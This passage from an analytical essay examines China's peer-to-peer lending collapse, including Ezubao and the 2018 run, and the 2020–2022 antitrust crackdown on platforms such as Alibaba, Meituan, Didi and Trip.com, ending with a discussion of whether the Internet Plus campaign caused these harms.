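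The model fits the timing, since a handful of platforms only matched lenders with borrowers before 2012, and almost all offered guarantees by 2016. It also fits the regulator's limited staffing. According to Chorzempa, the CBRC had only two or three full-time staff working on rules for thousands of platforms. But the model is too harsh in assuming that every uninspected guarantor steals the money. Huang (2022), a policy brief on the same research, reports that owners ran off in 1,219 of 6,292 recorded collapses, or 19%. A platform could also get into deep trouble while trying to honour its promises.

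### A shortfall that grows while savers get paid

Suppose a platform promises savers 10% a year, charges borrowers 20% and spends 5% of the money it raises on running costs. Every loan lasts a year, and 12% of the money lent is never repaid. The platform would break even if about 4% of its loans failed, so it loses money from the start. Savers put in 100 million yuan in the first year, 150 million in the second and 225 million in the third. At the start of each year, the platform uses new money to cover the previous year's shortfall and lends out the rest.

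In the first year, borrowers repay 88 million yuan plus 20% interest, or 105.6 million. After 5 million in costs, the platform has 100.6 million and owes savers 110 million, so it is 9.4 million short. It takes that sum from the second year's money, pays everyone in full and has 140.6 million left to lend.

| Millions of yuan, rounded | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised from savers | 100 | 150 | 225 |
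| Spent on last year's gap | 0 | 9.4 | 24.0 |
| Lent out | 100 | 140.6 | 201.0 |
| Repaid by borrowers, with interest | 105.6 | 148.5 | 212.2 |
| Running costs | 5 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Owed to savers | 110 | 165 | 247.5 |
| Hidden shortfall | 9.4 | 24.0 | 46.5 |

The pattern follows a simple rule:

this year's gap = 0.094 × money raised this year + 1.056 × last year's gap

The first term is the new loss on this year's business. The second is the gap carried over from before, which grows by 5.6% a year because a yuan used to fill it would otherwise have earned that much, after defaults, as a loan. By the end of the second year, the gap is slightly larger than the registered capital of the average Chinese platform in mid-2014. Yet no saver has lost anything, and the platform has more than doubled in size and looks successful from outside.

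Suppose no new money comes in after the third year. The platform has 201 million yuan to meet claims of 247.5 million. If it shares the money in proportion to claims, every saver gets 81% of what they are owed. If it pays in the order people ask, the first get everything and the last get nothing, so anyone who suspects a shortfall does best to ask at once. Many real platforms were in a worse position because their loans ran longer than savers' commitments, so they could not have collected the money in time.

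Stopping early would have led to much smaller losses. If savers kept bringing 225 million yuan a year, the platform would not fail until the end of its tenth year, when it would have about 4 million yuan to meet claims of 247.5 million. A matching platform with the same borrowers and costs would have paid savers a 0.6% return in the first year. Most would presumably have left, with their principal intact.

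Borrowers who repaid one platform by borrowing from another could also conceal losses. Chorzempa argued that they had long kept default rates artificially low. He suspected that when many savers withdrew at once, these borrowers would find no new lenders and default, much as American homeowners did in 2008 when they could no longer refinance.

### Ezubao

Ezubao opened in July 2014 and promised savers between 9% and 14.6% a year. It claimed to invest in leasing contracts, but DW, the German broadcaster, reported that a former executive had told investigators 95% of its projects were fake. The platform in the worked example had real borrowers, who repaid most of what they owed. Ezubao had hardly any, so almost all the money it paid savers must have come from other savers. Police shut it down in December 2015. Ding Ning, the chairman of its parent company, admitted to spending an estimated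 1.5 billion yuan on himself.

Published figures for the size of the Ezubao fraud differ because they measure different things. Chen, Kavuri and Milne put Ezubao's trading volume at 74.6 billion yuan, which probably counts some money more than once because savers reinvested it. Reuters reported after the trial that Ezubao had collected 59.8 billion yuan from more than 900,000 people and had failed to repay 38 billion. It had presumably paid back the other 22 billion or so, which would have helped it look sound. Some accounts, including that of Chen, Deakin and colleagues, put savers' losses at over 50 billion yuan, but that figure is closer to the amount raised.

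In September 2017 a Beijing court sentenced Ding and his brother to life in prison, and the two companies behind Ezubao had to pay 1.9 billion yuan in penalties. By then police had recovered some cash, property, cars, gold and jade, according to Caixin's *Court Sentences Former Executives of Online Lender to Life Imprisonment* (2017). Savers waited more than four years after the collapse for a first payment of about 35% of their money, as Song Jingli reported in *Investors in Ezubao Ponzi scheme finally get 35% of their money back*. If that share applies to the unpaid 38 billion yuan, savers were still missing about 25 billion.

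Ezubao's collapse did not set off a general panic. Tong Li found in *Essays on the Economics of Peer to Peer Lending* that default risk on other platforms rose afterwards and that those platforms had to pay savers more. Savers seem to have noticed the danger and demanded higher returns, which the platforms could pay only while money kept coming in. Lending peaked at 2.8 trillion yuan in 2017, but that total overstates the money at stake because loans usually lasted well under a year, so much of the money was counted more than once. Outstanding loans were roughly 1 trillion to 1.5 trillion yuan in 2018, depending on the source.

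### The run of 2018

Regulators had told platforms to register by the end of June 2018. In mid-June Guo Shuqing, the head of the banking and insurance regulator, publicly warned that anyone promised a return of 10% or more should be ready to lose their money. Chorzempa thinks the warning weakened a widespread belief that the government would rescue P2P savers. Many platforms also closed rather than meet the new standards, according to the chief executive of an online lender quoted in the Oman Observer's *Beijing struggles to defuse P2P lending crisis*.

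According to TechNode's *The rise and fall of China's online P2P lending* (2018), the number of platforms in trouble rose from 10 in May to 63 in June and 163 by the end of July. Between June and August, 243 failed. Chorzempa's figure of 268 for about the same period also includes platforms that had suspended withdrawals or come under investigation. In July the number of active investors fell by about 20%, and outstanding loans dropped from over 1.3 trillion yuan to under 1 trillion.

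Li, Li and Chang (2023), in *Bring the shadow to the light*, ranked platforms by their volume in autumn 2017, tracked them weekly through 2018, and compared the 30 largest with the rest before and after the registration deadline. The number of investors fell by 73% on the smaller platforms and 47% on the largest, and the number of borrowers fell by 46% and 21%. A custodian bank, a third-party guarantor or venture capital backing made no difference to how many people left, although savers normally took these as signs of quality. The researchers conclude that savers thought the biggest platforms were too big for the government to let them fail.

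They may also have judged that big platforms were better run. Either way, size did not protect platforms against hidden losses. Tuandai, the fifteenth-largest platform at the end of 2018, collapsed the following March, owing 14.5 billion yuan to 222,000 people.

Savers who had lost money planned a demonstration outside the regulator's Beijing headquarters on 6 August 2018. Police rounded up some of them, stopped others from travelling and cordoned off the financial district. In Hangzhou, where many platforms had their offices, authorities turned two sports stadiums into makeshift complaint centres.

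### What predicted failure

Savers couldn't see a platform's loans, so they looked for a powerful backer. Jiang and colleagues gathered survival data on more than 5,000 platforms and found that those with ties to state-owned enterprises were 87.2% less likely to fail. These platforms also attracted more than twice as many savers, despite paying interest rates about two percentage points lower. This doesn't prove that state backing made platforms safer, since state firms may have picked stronger ones. A few platforms that falsely claimed such ties resembled platforms without ties, but drew far more savers until someone exposed the claim.

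*The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms* (He and Li, 2020) found that platforms were less likely to go bankrupt or run off if they were large, had listed companies as major shareholders or disclosed more. Operators of failing platforms were much less likely to run off just before major political events, and their platforms were more likely to fail afterwards, so a quiet month before a big meeting in Beijing was weak evidence that the sector was healthy. *Factors affecting platform default risk in online peer-to-peer (P2P) lending business* (Yoon, Li and Feng, 2019) found that platforms under heavy competition let in riskier borrowers.

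Estimates of the share of failures caused by fraud vary widely. Huang's figures suggest that fraud accounted for about 26% of collapses, counting owners who ran off and platforms under investigation for fraud. Jiang and colleagues attribute 40% of closures to fraud, 18% to poor performance and the rest to unknown causes. Fraud appears much more common among the biggest failures. Gu and colleagues list 30 collapses that each left more than a billion yuan unpaid, and 27 of them involved a conviction for financial fraud. Some of the founders may not have set out to steal, since an operator who began by covering a small gap with new savers' money, as in the worked example, would end up running a Ponzi scheme.

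### Counting the losses

The damage surfaced late, according to Wangdai Zhijia's running totals, which Chen, Kavuri and Milne reproduce. By the end of 2017, more than 4,100 platforms had gone bust or run into difficulty, with 33 billion yuan in outstanding loans from 576,000 people. Nearly 1,300 more followed in 2018, with 143 billion yuan from about 1.6 million people, an average of some 91,000 yuan each. That year accounts for about a quarter of the platforms and four-fifths of the money in the record up to 2019. The totals are too low, since they include only 17 billion yuan in loans by the end of 2015, less than half of what Ezubao alone owed.

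In August 2020 Guo Shuqing gave a much larger official figure, saying on state television that platforms had left more than 800 billion yuan ($115 billion) unpaid to investors. The South China Morning Post's *China’s P2P ‘financial refugees’ face never ending wait* dates the amount to the end of June that year. Bloomberg's *China’s Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses* treats all of it as lost, but unpaid money includes loans that borrowers might still repay. In mid-2019 about 667 billion yuan of P2P loans was still outstanding, in addition to the 177 billion that Wangdai Zhijia had recorded on failed platforms. The two amounts add up to roughly Guo's figure, which probably covers both. By February 2021 police had recovered assets worth more than 80 billion yuan, about a tenth of the total, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced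 P2P Platforms* (2021).

### A small sector with scattered losses

Chen, Deakin and colleagues calculate that outstanding P2P loans in 2018 came to 1.49 trillion yuan, about 0.7% of the assets of China's commercial banks. Moody's, the credit rating agency, put the share at 0.3%. New P2P loans were nearly 40% as large as new bank loans in mid-2016 and again in early 2018, but this was partly because P2P loans were short, so savers lent the same yuan several times while a bank mortgage counted once. Outstanding loans are the better guide to how much could go wrong at one time, and by that measure P2P lending was too small to threaten the banks directly.

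P2P lending could have hurt the traditional financial system through its links to banks and insurers. Banks held customers' money for the platforms, and insurers had begun to replace the failed guarantee companies. A risk expert in Hangzhou told Chen, Deakin and colleagues in 2017 that insurance companies often did not understand the sector well. Other interviewees thought P2P lending was too detached from the traditional financial system to endanger it, and Chorzempa noted in 2018 that earlier failures worth billions of yuan had caused no wider financial instability. Chen, Deakin and colleagues decline to give a verdict, because platforms differed so much and regulators did not know who bore the risk.

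Failure spread within the P2P lending sector as savers fled sound and unsound platforms alike and guarantee companies passed losses from one firm to another. The risk was therefore systemic for P2P lending. The 2018 run is good evidence that it was not systemic for China's financial system as a whole, because the banks carried on even though the run shrank the sector by about a quarter in a month.

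The losses also mattered to the state because they fell directly on savers across the country, many of whom could not afford them. When a bank's borrowers default, its shareholders take the first losses, and a moneylender who lends his own money bears the whole loss. P2P platforms had almost no capital, so savers had no such protection. Although the government had never formally backed the platforms, in August 2018 the regulator called in China's four big state-owned bad-debt companies, which the government had created two decades earlier to rescue its largest banks. Accounts differ on whether they were supposed to buy the failed loans or only help sell them.

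## Platform concentration and the crackdown of 2020 to 2022

By 2020 hundreds of millions of people used Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Didi to shop, pay, order meals and travel, so the government could not close these companies the way it could close the P2P lenders, which the economy could do without. One of the main worries about them was concentration, meaning that a few firms hold most of a market.

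Economists measure concentration from market shares. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) squares every firm's percentage share and adds the squares, so large firms count for more:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) took over antitrust enforcement in 2018. When it ruled against Alibaba in 2021, it published five years of figures for online retail. Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* includes them in translation.

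| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's share of revenue at the ten main platforms | 86.1% | 75.8% | 78.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Alibaba's share of all goods sold online | 76.2% | 70.0% | 63.6% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| HHI, by platform revenue | 7,408 | 6,008 | 6,375 | 5,925 | 5,350 |

Alibaba accounts for about 5,065 of the 5,350 points in the 2019 index. (The 2015 index is exactly the square of Alibaba's share, so SAMR seems to have left out its rivals that year, and the true figure was slightly higher.) Online retail was extremely concentrated throughout but became less so during the Internet Plus years.

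The sale of a company with little revenue can still concentrate a market. Uber's Chinese business had revenue of only $60 million in 2015, according to Fortune (2016). But it was the second-largest ride-hailing company in the country, and its sale to Didi left Didi with nearly the whole market.

Dependence is different again, and means that users cannot leave without a heavy loss. A passenger can switch ride-hailing apps in a minute if a rival exists, but a shop on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, cannot take its regular customers, reviews and sales records to another site. SAMR found that 98% of Alibaba's shoppers stayed from one year to the next, so a seller who left would lose access to most of them. Dependence can also arise in a market with many firms, for example when a restaurant gets nearly all its orders from one of five equal apps or a company builds its work around one of several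 AI models.

### How a few platforms came to dominate

Shoppers prefer a marketplace with many sellers, and sellers prefer one with many shoppers. This network effect tends to widen an early lead, so investors in the 2010s were willing to lose a great deal of money to gain one.

Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, gained its lead because it solved a problem of trust by holding a buyer's money until the goods arrived. According to *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022), this was a legal grey area, and Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, said on entering it that he was prepared to go to jail. The central bank wrote rules for such services in 2010 and licensed Alipay in 2011. By mid-2019 Alipay had 647 million monthly users. Tencent had built a rival payment service into its messaging app, WeChat, which had nearly 1.2 billion monthly users, and 79% of small and medium-sized retailers accepted the service.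 These figures measure reach, not market share, since a shop can accept both.

Alibaba and Tencent then closed their systems to each other. WeChat users could not open a link to a Taobao product, and Taobao did not accept Tencent's payments. Both companies also bought stakes in younger firms, and by 2019 Tencent had invested in more than 800. Zhang argues that most start-ups had to ally with one of the two to survive.

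Ride-hailing became concentrated through subsidies and mergers. Didi merged with its main competitor, Kuaidi Dache, in 2015, which gave the combined company 99% of taxi-hailing. It then competed with Uber for private-car rides. According to Fortune, Didi's subsidies and losses exceeded $1 billion a year, and Uber was losing $1 billion a year in China. On 1 August 2016, Uber agreed to sell its Chinese business to Didi. Didi had claimed 87% of the market before the deal, and estimates of the two companies' combined share exceeded 95%. A year later, Caixin's *One Year On, Didi-Uber Union Still Under Antitrust Scrutiny* (2017) put the merged company's share at 80%. The estimates probably count different rides. A broader definition of the market suited Didi, which could say that it also competed with ordinary taxis.

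In shopping and food delivery, the leading firms also stopped sellers from using rivals. From 2015 Alibaba made merchants "choose one from two". Suppose a clothing firm makes 70% of its profit on Alibaba's sites and 30% on JD.com, a competing retailer. Forced to choose, it leaves JD.com, even if JD.com charges lower fees. To keep the firm, JD.com would have to offer more than 2.3 times as much profit as before. Every seller that leaves also makes JD.com less attractive to shoppers, which gives the next seller less reason to stay. Alibaba could press merchants because it decided where their goods appeared in search results and could monitor how they were doing on other sites. Meituan, the largest food delivery firm, took deposits from merchants under exclusivity agreements.

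### Why regulators rarely used the Anti-Monopoly Law

China's Anti-Monopoly Law came into force in 2008, but officials found it harder to use against platforms than against other companies. In 2015 they fined the American chipmaker Qualcomm 6.088 billion yuan, a record until the Alibaba case, as the lawyer 解 (2021) notes in *182亿反垄断处罚决定抢先看*. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court, ruling on a dispute between the software company Qihoo and Tencent, stressed that internet markets change fast and are easy to enter, which made it difficult to prove that any firm was dominant. Three agencies also shared enforcement until 2018, with the commerce ministry handling mergers.

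The day after Didi and Uber announced their merger, for example, the ministry said it had received no application to approve the deal, Fortune reported. Didi replied that it did not need to apply. The law required a filing only above certain revenues, and Didi argued that the two companies' combined annual revenue was less than 10 billion yuan. It added that Uber China's revenue was below a separate minimum of about $65 million for each company.

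Whether Didi was right depended on how to count a platform's revenue. Suppose an app arranges 100 million rides in a year at 20 yuan each, keeps a fifth of each fare and gives out 5 yuan per ride in subsidies. Passengers pay 2 billion yuan in fares, and the app's commission is 400 million yuan, or roughly $60 million. After 500 million yuan in subsidies, the app has lost 100 million. A firm can therefore use subsidies to win most of a market and still look too small for a merger review. Wang Junlin, a Beijing antitrust lawyer, told Caixin that Didi's revenue arguably ought to include the subsidies.

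The companies' legal structure was another obstacle. Many Chinese internet firms got around limits on foreign ownership by using a variable interest entity (VIE), in which foreign investors own an offshore company that controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of shares. According to Zhang, no agency wanted to rule on VIEs, because a ruling might seem to legalise them. Alibaba and Tencent made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority, which did not review a VIE deal until April 2020. Conventus Law (2016) listed VIEs among the unsettled questions in the Didi case, along with whether the ministry would use its power to examine a merger below the thresholds.

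After receiving a complaint, the ministry interviewed Didi at least twice, and it was still asking for information in July 2017. By then the companies had merged their operations, and some lawyers thought it was too late to undo the merger. The maximum penalty for failing to file was 500,000 yuan, about $75,000, on a deal that created a $35 billion company. Trivium China, in *Didi’s new antitrust probe* (2021), reported that SAMR had opened a fresh investigation of the merger in December 2021, more than five years after the deal.

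A prompt review might still have approved the deal. Uber China was losing $1 billion a year and might have left the country anyway. But the ministry could have set conditions while the two companies were still separate. It would also have had to collect figures on ride-hailing, since another lawyer complained to Caixin that nobody had them.

Officials were just as lenient about exclusivity. JD.com complained to the antitrust regulator about Alibaba, but the regulator relied on other laws with low maximum fines, which firms treated as a business cost. Officials also had reason to think Beijing wanted leniency. Premier Li Keqiang praised "accommodating and prudent" regulation in 2017, and the government's annual work reports repeated the idea from 2018 to 2020.

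### From Ant's listing to the Didi fine

The change began with Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that ran Alipay. Ant arranged small loans for hundreds of millions of people and small businesses, but banks provided almost 98% of the money. Ant therefore had the same weak incentive to screen borrowers as a P2P platform that earned its income from fees. The central bank had long wanted to regulate Ant as a financial holding company, with stricter capital requirements, and was drafting rules in 2018. Meanwhile, the securities regulator fast-tracked Ant's listing, which was to be the world's largest.

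On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality and mocked international banking rules. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank published rebuttals for three days. On 31 October a financial stability committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that regulators should treat similar financial businesses alike. The Shanghai Stock Exchange halted Ant Group's listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. In December the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, prioritised antitrust enforcement and "preventing the excessive expansion of capital", and SAMR opened its case against Alibaba.

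SAMR issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the guidelines confirmed that mergers involving VIEs are subject to review and gave SAMR broad discretion to investigate platform deals. In the November 2020 draft, SAMR had proposed skipping the step of defining the market in difficult cases and treating a platform's data as a possible essential facility, which rivals might have a right to use. It dropped both ideas from the final version, which Zhang takes as a sign that the companies could still lobby during the crackdown.

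Three large penalties followed.

| Company | Decision | Penalty | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | SAMR, 10 April 2021 | 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), 4% of its 2019 domestic sales | Anti-Monopoly Law, Article 17: a dominant firm restricting whom others may deal with |
| Meituan | SAMR, 8 October 2021 | 3.442 billion yuan ($533 million), 3% of its 2020 domestic sales | The same article |
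| Didi | Cyberspace Administration, 21 July 2022 | 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), plus 1 million yuan each for two executives | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law |

SAMR found that Meituan had abused its dominance since 2018 (China Daily, *Chinese internet giant Meituan fined over 3.4b yuan for monopoly conduct*, 2021). Meituan had to return 1.29 billion yuan of deposits to merchants, improve its commission system and protect delivery riders' rights (Caixin, *Takeout Giant Meituan Fined $533 Million for Anti-Competitive Behavior*, 2021). Alibaba gave up its right to a defence or a hearing, and SAMR penalised it four days after setting out the charges (Wolters Kluwer, *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*).

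The Didi case was about data and national security, although it is often grouped with the antitrust cases. The Cyberspace Administration opened a security review on 2 July 2021, two days after Didi listed in New York, reportedly against official advice to wait. A year later it announced 16 violations, including the illegal collection of nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and the excessive collection of 107 million pieces of face recognition data. Webster (2022) translated the decision in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. The agency said the violations began in June 2015 and lasted seven years. The State Council had promised a law on personal information in its 2015 Internet Plus document, but the Personal Information Protection Law took effect only in November 2021, two months after the Data Security Law and four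 months after the review began.

Regulators also reviewed past mergers. In July 2021 SAMR imposed 22 fines of 500,000 yuan each, the maximum, on Alibaba, Tencent, Didi and others for deals they had not reported. It said the deals had not restricted competition, so none had to be undone, the South China Morning Post reported. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2022) counts more than 100 such penalties in 2021, over 80 of them involving platforms. Even 100 fines of that size would total 50 million yuan, less than a third of 1% of Alibaba's fine for exclusivity. Other steps mattered more for competition. *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, the annual enforcement report of the antitrust bureau (国家反垄断局), records that the bureau blocked a merger of leading game-streaming platforms and ended exclusive licences in online music.

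### Why Chinese regulation swings

Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese antitrust, traces the swing to how information moves through the government. Leaders in Beijing have enormous power but little specialised knowledge, so they leave the details to regulators, whose careers depend on pleasing them. When leaders are promoting a technology, regulators take a risk if they attack the companies behind it, and may look obstructive if they report problems. Companies make this worse by hiring former officials and selling early stakes to politically connected investors, and censorship hides much of the public's anger. The leaders therefore hear about a problem late, often during a crisis, and then order action. Every agency rushes to show zeal, and the courts rarely restrain them.

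Zhang calls this the HAPPY model, for hierarchy, adaptability, parochialism, pliancy and yelp (what the public has to do to be heard). Zhang bases the account of lobbying on detailed cases. The E-Commerce Law of 2018 took five years and more than 100 conferences, and legislators dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties in the early drafts after the companies lobbied the top leaders. Officials drafting the ride-hailing rules first required platforms to sign labour contracts with drivers, then allowed other arrangements. The Cyber Security Law, which leaders wanted quickly, took only a year to draft. The theory also fits the promotion records of local leaders, who gained from following central policy after 2013.

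Poor information explains the delay less well in Ant's case. The central bank had been pressing for tighter rules since at least 2018 and had published some of its proposals. The leadership had set up the financial stability committee in 2017 to keep new products from escaping supervision. It probably knew a fair amount about Ant's risks and tolerated them. Zhang does explain why the central bank was bolder than other agencies, since it has to rescue failing banks and so bears the cost of lax regulation. But if the central bank was already pressing for tighter rules, poor information cannot be the whole reason for the delay. The leaders' preference for growth must account for a good part of it.

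In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders loosen control and use technology for growth when they see the country as technologically weak, and reassert control when they see it as strong. They describe a permissive period from 2017 to early 2020 and a crackdown from 2020 to late 2022. During the crackdown, Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition and economic growth rebounded to 8.4% in 2021, so the country seemed able to withstand tighter control. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese AI seemed to have fallen behind. Growth fell to 3.1% that year, and Beijing loosened control again.

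Some of the dates don't fit this account well. The exchange halted Ant's listing in 2020, when the economy grew only 2.3%, so strong growth may explain why the crackdown continued but not why it started. Zhang also describes American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE as a "sputnik moment" that made Chinese leaders feel vulnerable, at about the time Singer and Sheehan find them confident. The crackdown also began to soften before ChatGPT's release, which fits economic weakness better than technological shock. In April 2022, a guideline from the party leadership and the State Council called for "digital platform enterprises with global influence" (Competition Policy International, 2022). However, Singer and Sheehan are mainly explaining AI policy, and four periods in eight years are few for testing a theory with two causes.

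The two accounts are compatible. Zhang mostly explains why problems build up and why enforcement is so heavy when it comes, while Singer and Sheehan explain when leaders are likely to order it. Zhang's account seems better supported for platforms because it rests on specific laws, complaints and mergers that readers can check.

### What the crackdown cost

The fines were small for companies of this size. Alibaba's was about 0.4% of its December 2020 market value of 4.12 trillion yuan. Its shares rose 7.8% after the announcement, when executives told analysts they knew of no other antitrust problem apart from the review of past mergers, according to the Financial Times' *Alibaba shares soar after record antitrust fine*. A rise of that size was worth more than ten times the fine. Investors had evidently feared something worse, and the end of that uncertainty mattered more to them than the fine.

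Meituan's shares rose about 2% on the day of its fine. Finet, a Hong Kong financial news service, quoted a broker who said the foreign press had expected a $1 billion penalty, so part of the rise reflected relief that the fine was smaller. The rise is still hard to reconcile with the idea that antitrust law itself was ruining the platform companies. Didi's share price, by contrast, fell drastically after its security review opened, and the company later delisted from New York.

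Zhang (2024), in *High Wire*, finds that the crackdown led private firms to retreat from the technology industry while the state advanced, and pushed investors from consumer internet companies towards "hardcore" technologies that matter in the rivalry with the United States. Beijing may count the second effect as a success, though it left founders of consumer start-ups with less money. Investment in Chinese AI firms fell by about two-thirds between 2021 and 2024, but the crackdown was only one cause. The same years brought the Zero COVID lockdowns, a property crisis, American chip controls and, by 2023, a net outflow of foreign investment.

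Of the crackdown's effects, investors' distrust has probably lasted longest. Investors can estimate the cost of an antitrust rule and adjust, but they have a much harder time estimating the chance that officials will stop a listing two days before trading starts or ban a whole line of business, as they did with much of the private tutoring industry in 2021.

### What sellers and shoppers gained

SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop restricting where merchants sold their goods or ran promotions, and to report on its compliance annually for three years. It also urged Alibaba to open its systems to other platforms. Merchants could in principle sell through several sites and bargain over fees, and restaurants got their deposits back. In December 2021 China's antitrust chief declared an early victory over "choose one from two", the practice of making merchants sell on only one platform.

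That was the regulator's assessment of its own work, and there is little independent evidence that sellers got better terms. Shoppers already had somewhat more choice before the crackdown, since Alibaba's share of online sales had fallen from 76% to 62% by 2019 while its exclusivity demands were in force. Its rivals might have gained faster without those demands, but the market shares alone are not enough to tell. In a later interview, The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang said that the big firms had built up so much power under lax regulation that changing the competitive landscape would be extremely difficult.

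### Overdue and badly handled

There is a good case that the crackdown was overdue. The Anti-Monopoly Law had been in force for 12 years when SAMR opened the Alibaba case. Alibaba had been forcing merchants to choose between it and rival platforms since 2015, its market share was public knowledge, and a competitor had complained. Smaller fines under weaker laws had changed nothing. Defenders of the crackdown can fairly add that companies with so many political allies would have kept ignoring regulators until Beijing frightened them.

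Still, the most useful result came from ordinary law enforcement. SAMR fined Alibaba and Meituan under an article already in the law, for conduct it could describe precisely, and both companies' shares rose. SAMR's predecessors could have brought much the same case against Alibaba in 2016 or 2017. The worst shocks to investors came from interventions around stock market listings, where the timing made the damage larger than necessary. One regulator was hurrying Ant to market while another was writing rules that would change the company's value. If the central bank had finished those rules first, investors could have priced them in, and Ant would have faced the same limits on its lending.

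The crackdown was overdue, but the way regulators carried it out caused avoidable harm. Years of delay contributed to that harm by leaving them with several large problems to deal with at once. It is impossible to say how much of the fall in investment was avoidable, given everything else that went wrong in the Chinese economy.

### Support for platforms and new cases by 2026

Caixin (2025) reported that by January 2025 the State Council was again stressing platforms' contribution to employment and calling for regular supervision and better protection for workers and consumers. Antitrust enforcement has continued, one company or market at a time.

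In July 2026 SAMR ordered Trip.com, China's largest online travel agency, to pay 5.179 billion yuan, including a 3.521 billion yuan fine and 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains. Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026) reported that the company had required some hotels to deal with it exclusively and to offer it the lowest price on the internet. Trip.com also had to refund 122 million yuan it had taken from hotels. SAMR had opened the case in January after complaints in 2025.

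The abuse began long before the complaints. Trip.com had been doing this since 2020, according to Global Times' *China’s top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026), so it continued through the crackdown and the fines on Alibaba and Meituan. The penalty came about six years after the conduct began, roughly the same delay as in Alibaba's case. Regulators had become calmer, but apparently no quicker to notice abuse. Trip.com's method was also harder to see, because it rewarded exclusive hotels with more traffic. Experts quoted in China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026) said the case extended scrutiny from explicit exclusivity agreements to algorithms that can have similar effects.

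Food delivery companies were fighting another subsidy war. In June 2026 SAMR published ten draft rules that would stop platforms from forcing merchants to join subsidy schemes and from selling below cost (Yin, 2026, *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*). Platforms would also have to disclose data on their subsidies (Xu, 2026, *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*). In ride-hailing, officials had let a similar subsidy war continue until the two sides merged. Acting earlier is riskier in one respect, because subsidies also make meals cheaper and newcomers often use them to win customers. A badly drafted ban could protect the market leader.

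In September 2026 SAMR's Beijing branch began investigating a Meituan subsidiary, an Alibaba subsidiary and two other travel companies, Tongcheng and Tujia. The suspected offences fall under the law on unfair competition, although the Straits Times headline, *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026), calls them antitrust violations. Meituan also wants to buy a stake in Maiyatian, and China News Service reported in October 2026 that officials were answering questions about a public hearing on the purchase. Didi and Uber had merged ten years earlier without filing any papers.

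## Whether the campaigns caused the harm

The P2P collapse and the platform crackdown both came after Internet Plus, but the campaign was a cause only if savers would have lost noticeably less, or the big platforms would have gained noticeably less power, had the State Council never launched it. The campaign covered the whole country at once, so there is no untouched province for comparison.

The answer also depends on when the campaign began. Premier Li Keqiang mentioned Internet Plus in the government's work report in March 2015, and the action plan followed in July, according to Shine's *China unveils 'Internet Plus' action plan to fuel growth*. But the State Council had been encouraging internet finance since 2013, and the state looks more to blame if those two earlier years count as part of the same campaign.

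### What would probably have happened anyway

P2P lending was growing fast before the campaign. The number of platforms nearly doubled, from 800 in 2013 to 1,575 in 2014. Chen, Kavuri and Milne give two series for annual lending, one from the website Wangdai Zhijia and the other from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The two series differ on what happened in 2015.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
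|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wangdai Zhijia, $ billion | 15.9 | 37.9 | 147.3 | 309.6 |
| Growth on previous year | 5.0 times | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 2.1 times |
| Cambridge, $ billion | 5.5 | 23.8 | 97.6 | 201.3 |
| Growth on previous year | – | 4.3 times | 4.1 times | 2.1 times |

In the campaign year, growth sped up according to Wangdai Zhijia's figures and slowed very slightly according to Cambridge's. If Internet Plus had transformed the market, growth should have jumped in both series. The campaign may still have contributed, because markets usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, and this one quadrupled again from a much larger base.

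Demand for P2P lending also predated the campaign. Savers earned little at the banks because the state held down deposit rates to give favoured borrowers cheap loans. Klein and Pettis, whom Chen, Deakin and colleagues cite, estimate that this policy transferred about 5% of GDP a year away from savers between 2000 and 2013. Small firms had as much reason to look beyond the banks, since in one survey only 14% had a bank loan or line of credit.

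The stock market complicates any comparison of the months before and after July 2015. Shanghai's main share index rose by about 110% in the year to June 2015, then fell 32% in early July, just as the State Council's plan came out. Some savers who sold their shares probably moved the money into P2P loans, which promised a fixed return. That would have raised lending in the same months when the campaign might have raised it.

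Officials had other reasons to tolerate the platforms. The Communist Party leadership adopted financial inclusion as a goal in November 2013, and the State Council issued a five-year plan for it on December 31, 2015. Chen, Deakin and colleagues attribute the hands-off approach to both inclusion and innovation policy, Internet Plus in particular. Martin Chorzempa told Future Nexus, a fintech publication, that the central bank identified many of the problems in P2P lending in 2013 but did not act. Ezubao, the biggest fraud, opened in July 2014, eight months before the premier's speech.

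The argument that Internet Plus produced dominant platforms is weaker still. Network effects favour whichever marketplace is ahead, and Google and Amazon came to dominate their American markets without a campaign of this kind. Didi and Kuaidi agreed to merge a month before the premier's speech, and Alibaba's share of online retail fell during the campaign years. The campaign could still have made regulators slower to challenge mergers and exclusivity demands, because local and national officials' careers depended heavily on following Beijing's priorities. But regulators had hardly used the Anti-Monopoly Law against platforms before 2015 either.

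### How the campaign could have made things worse

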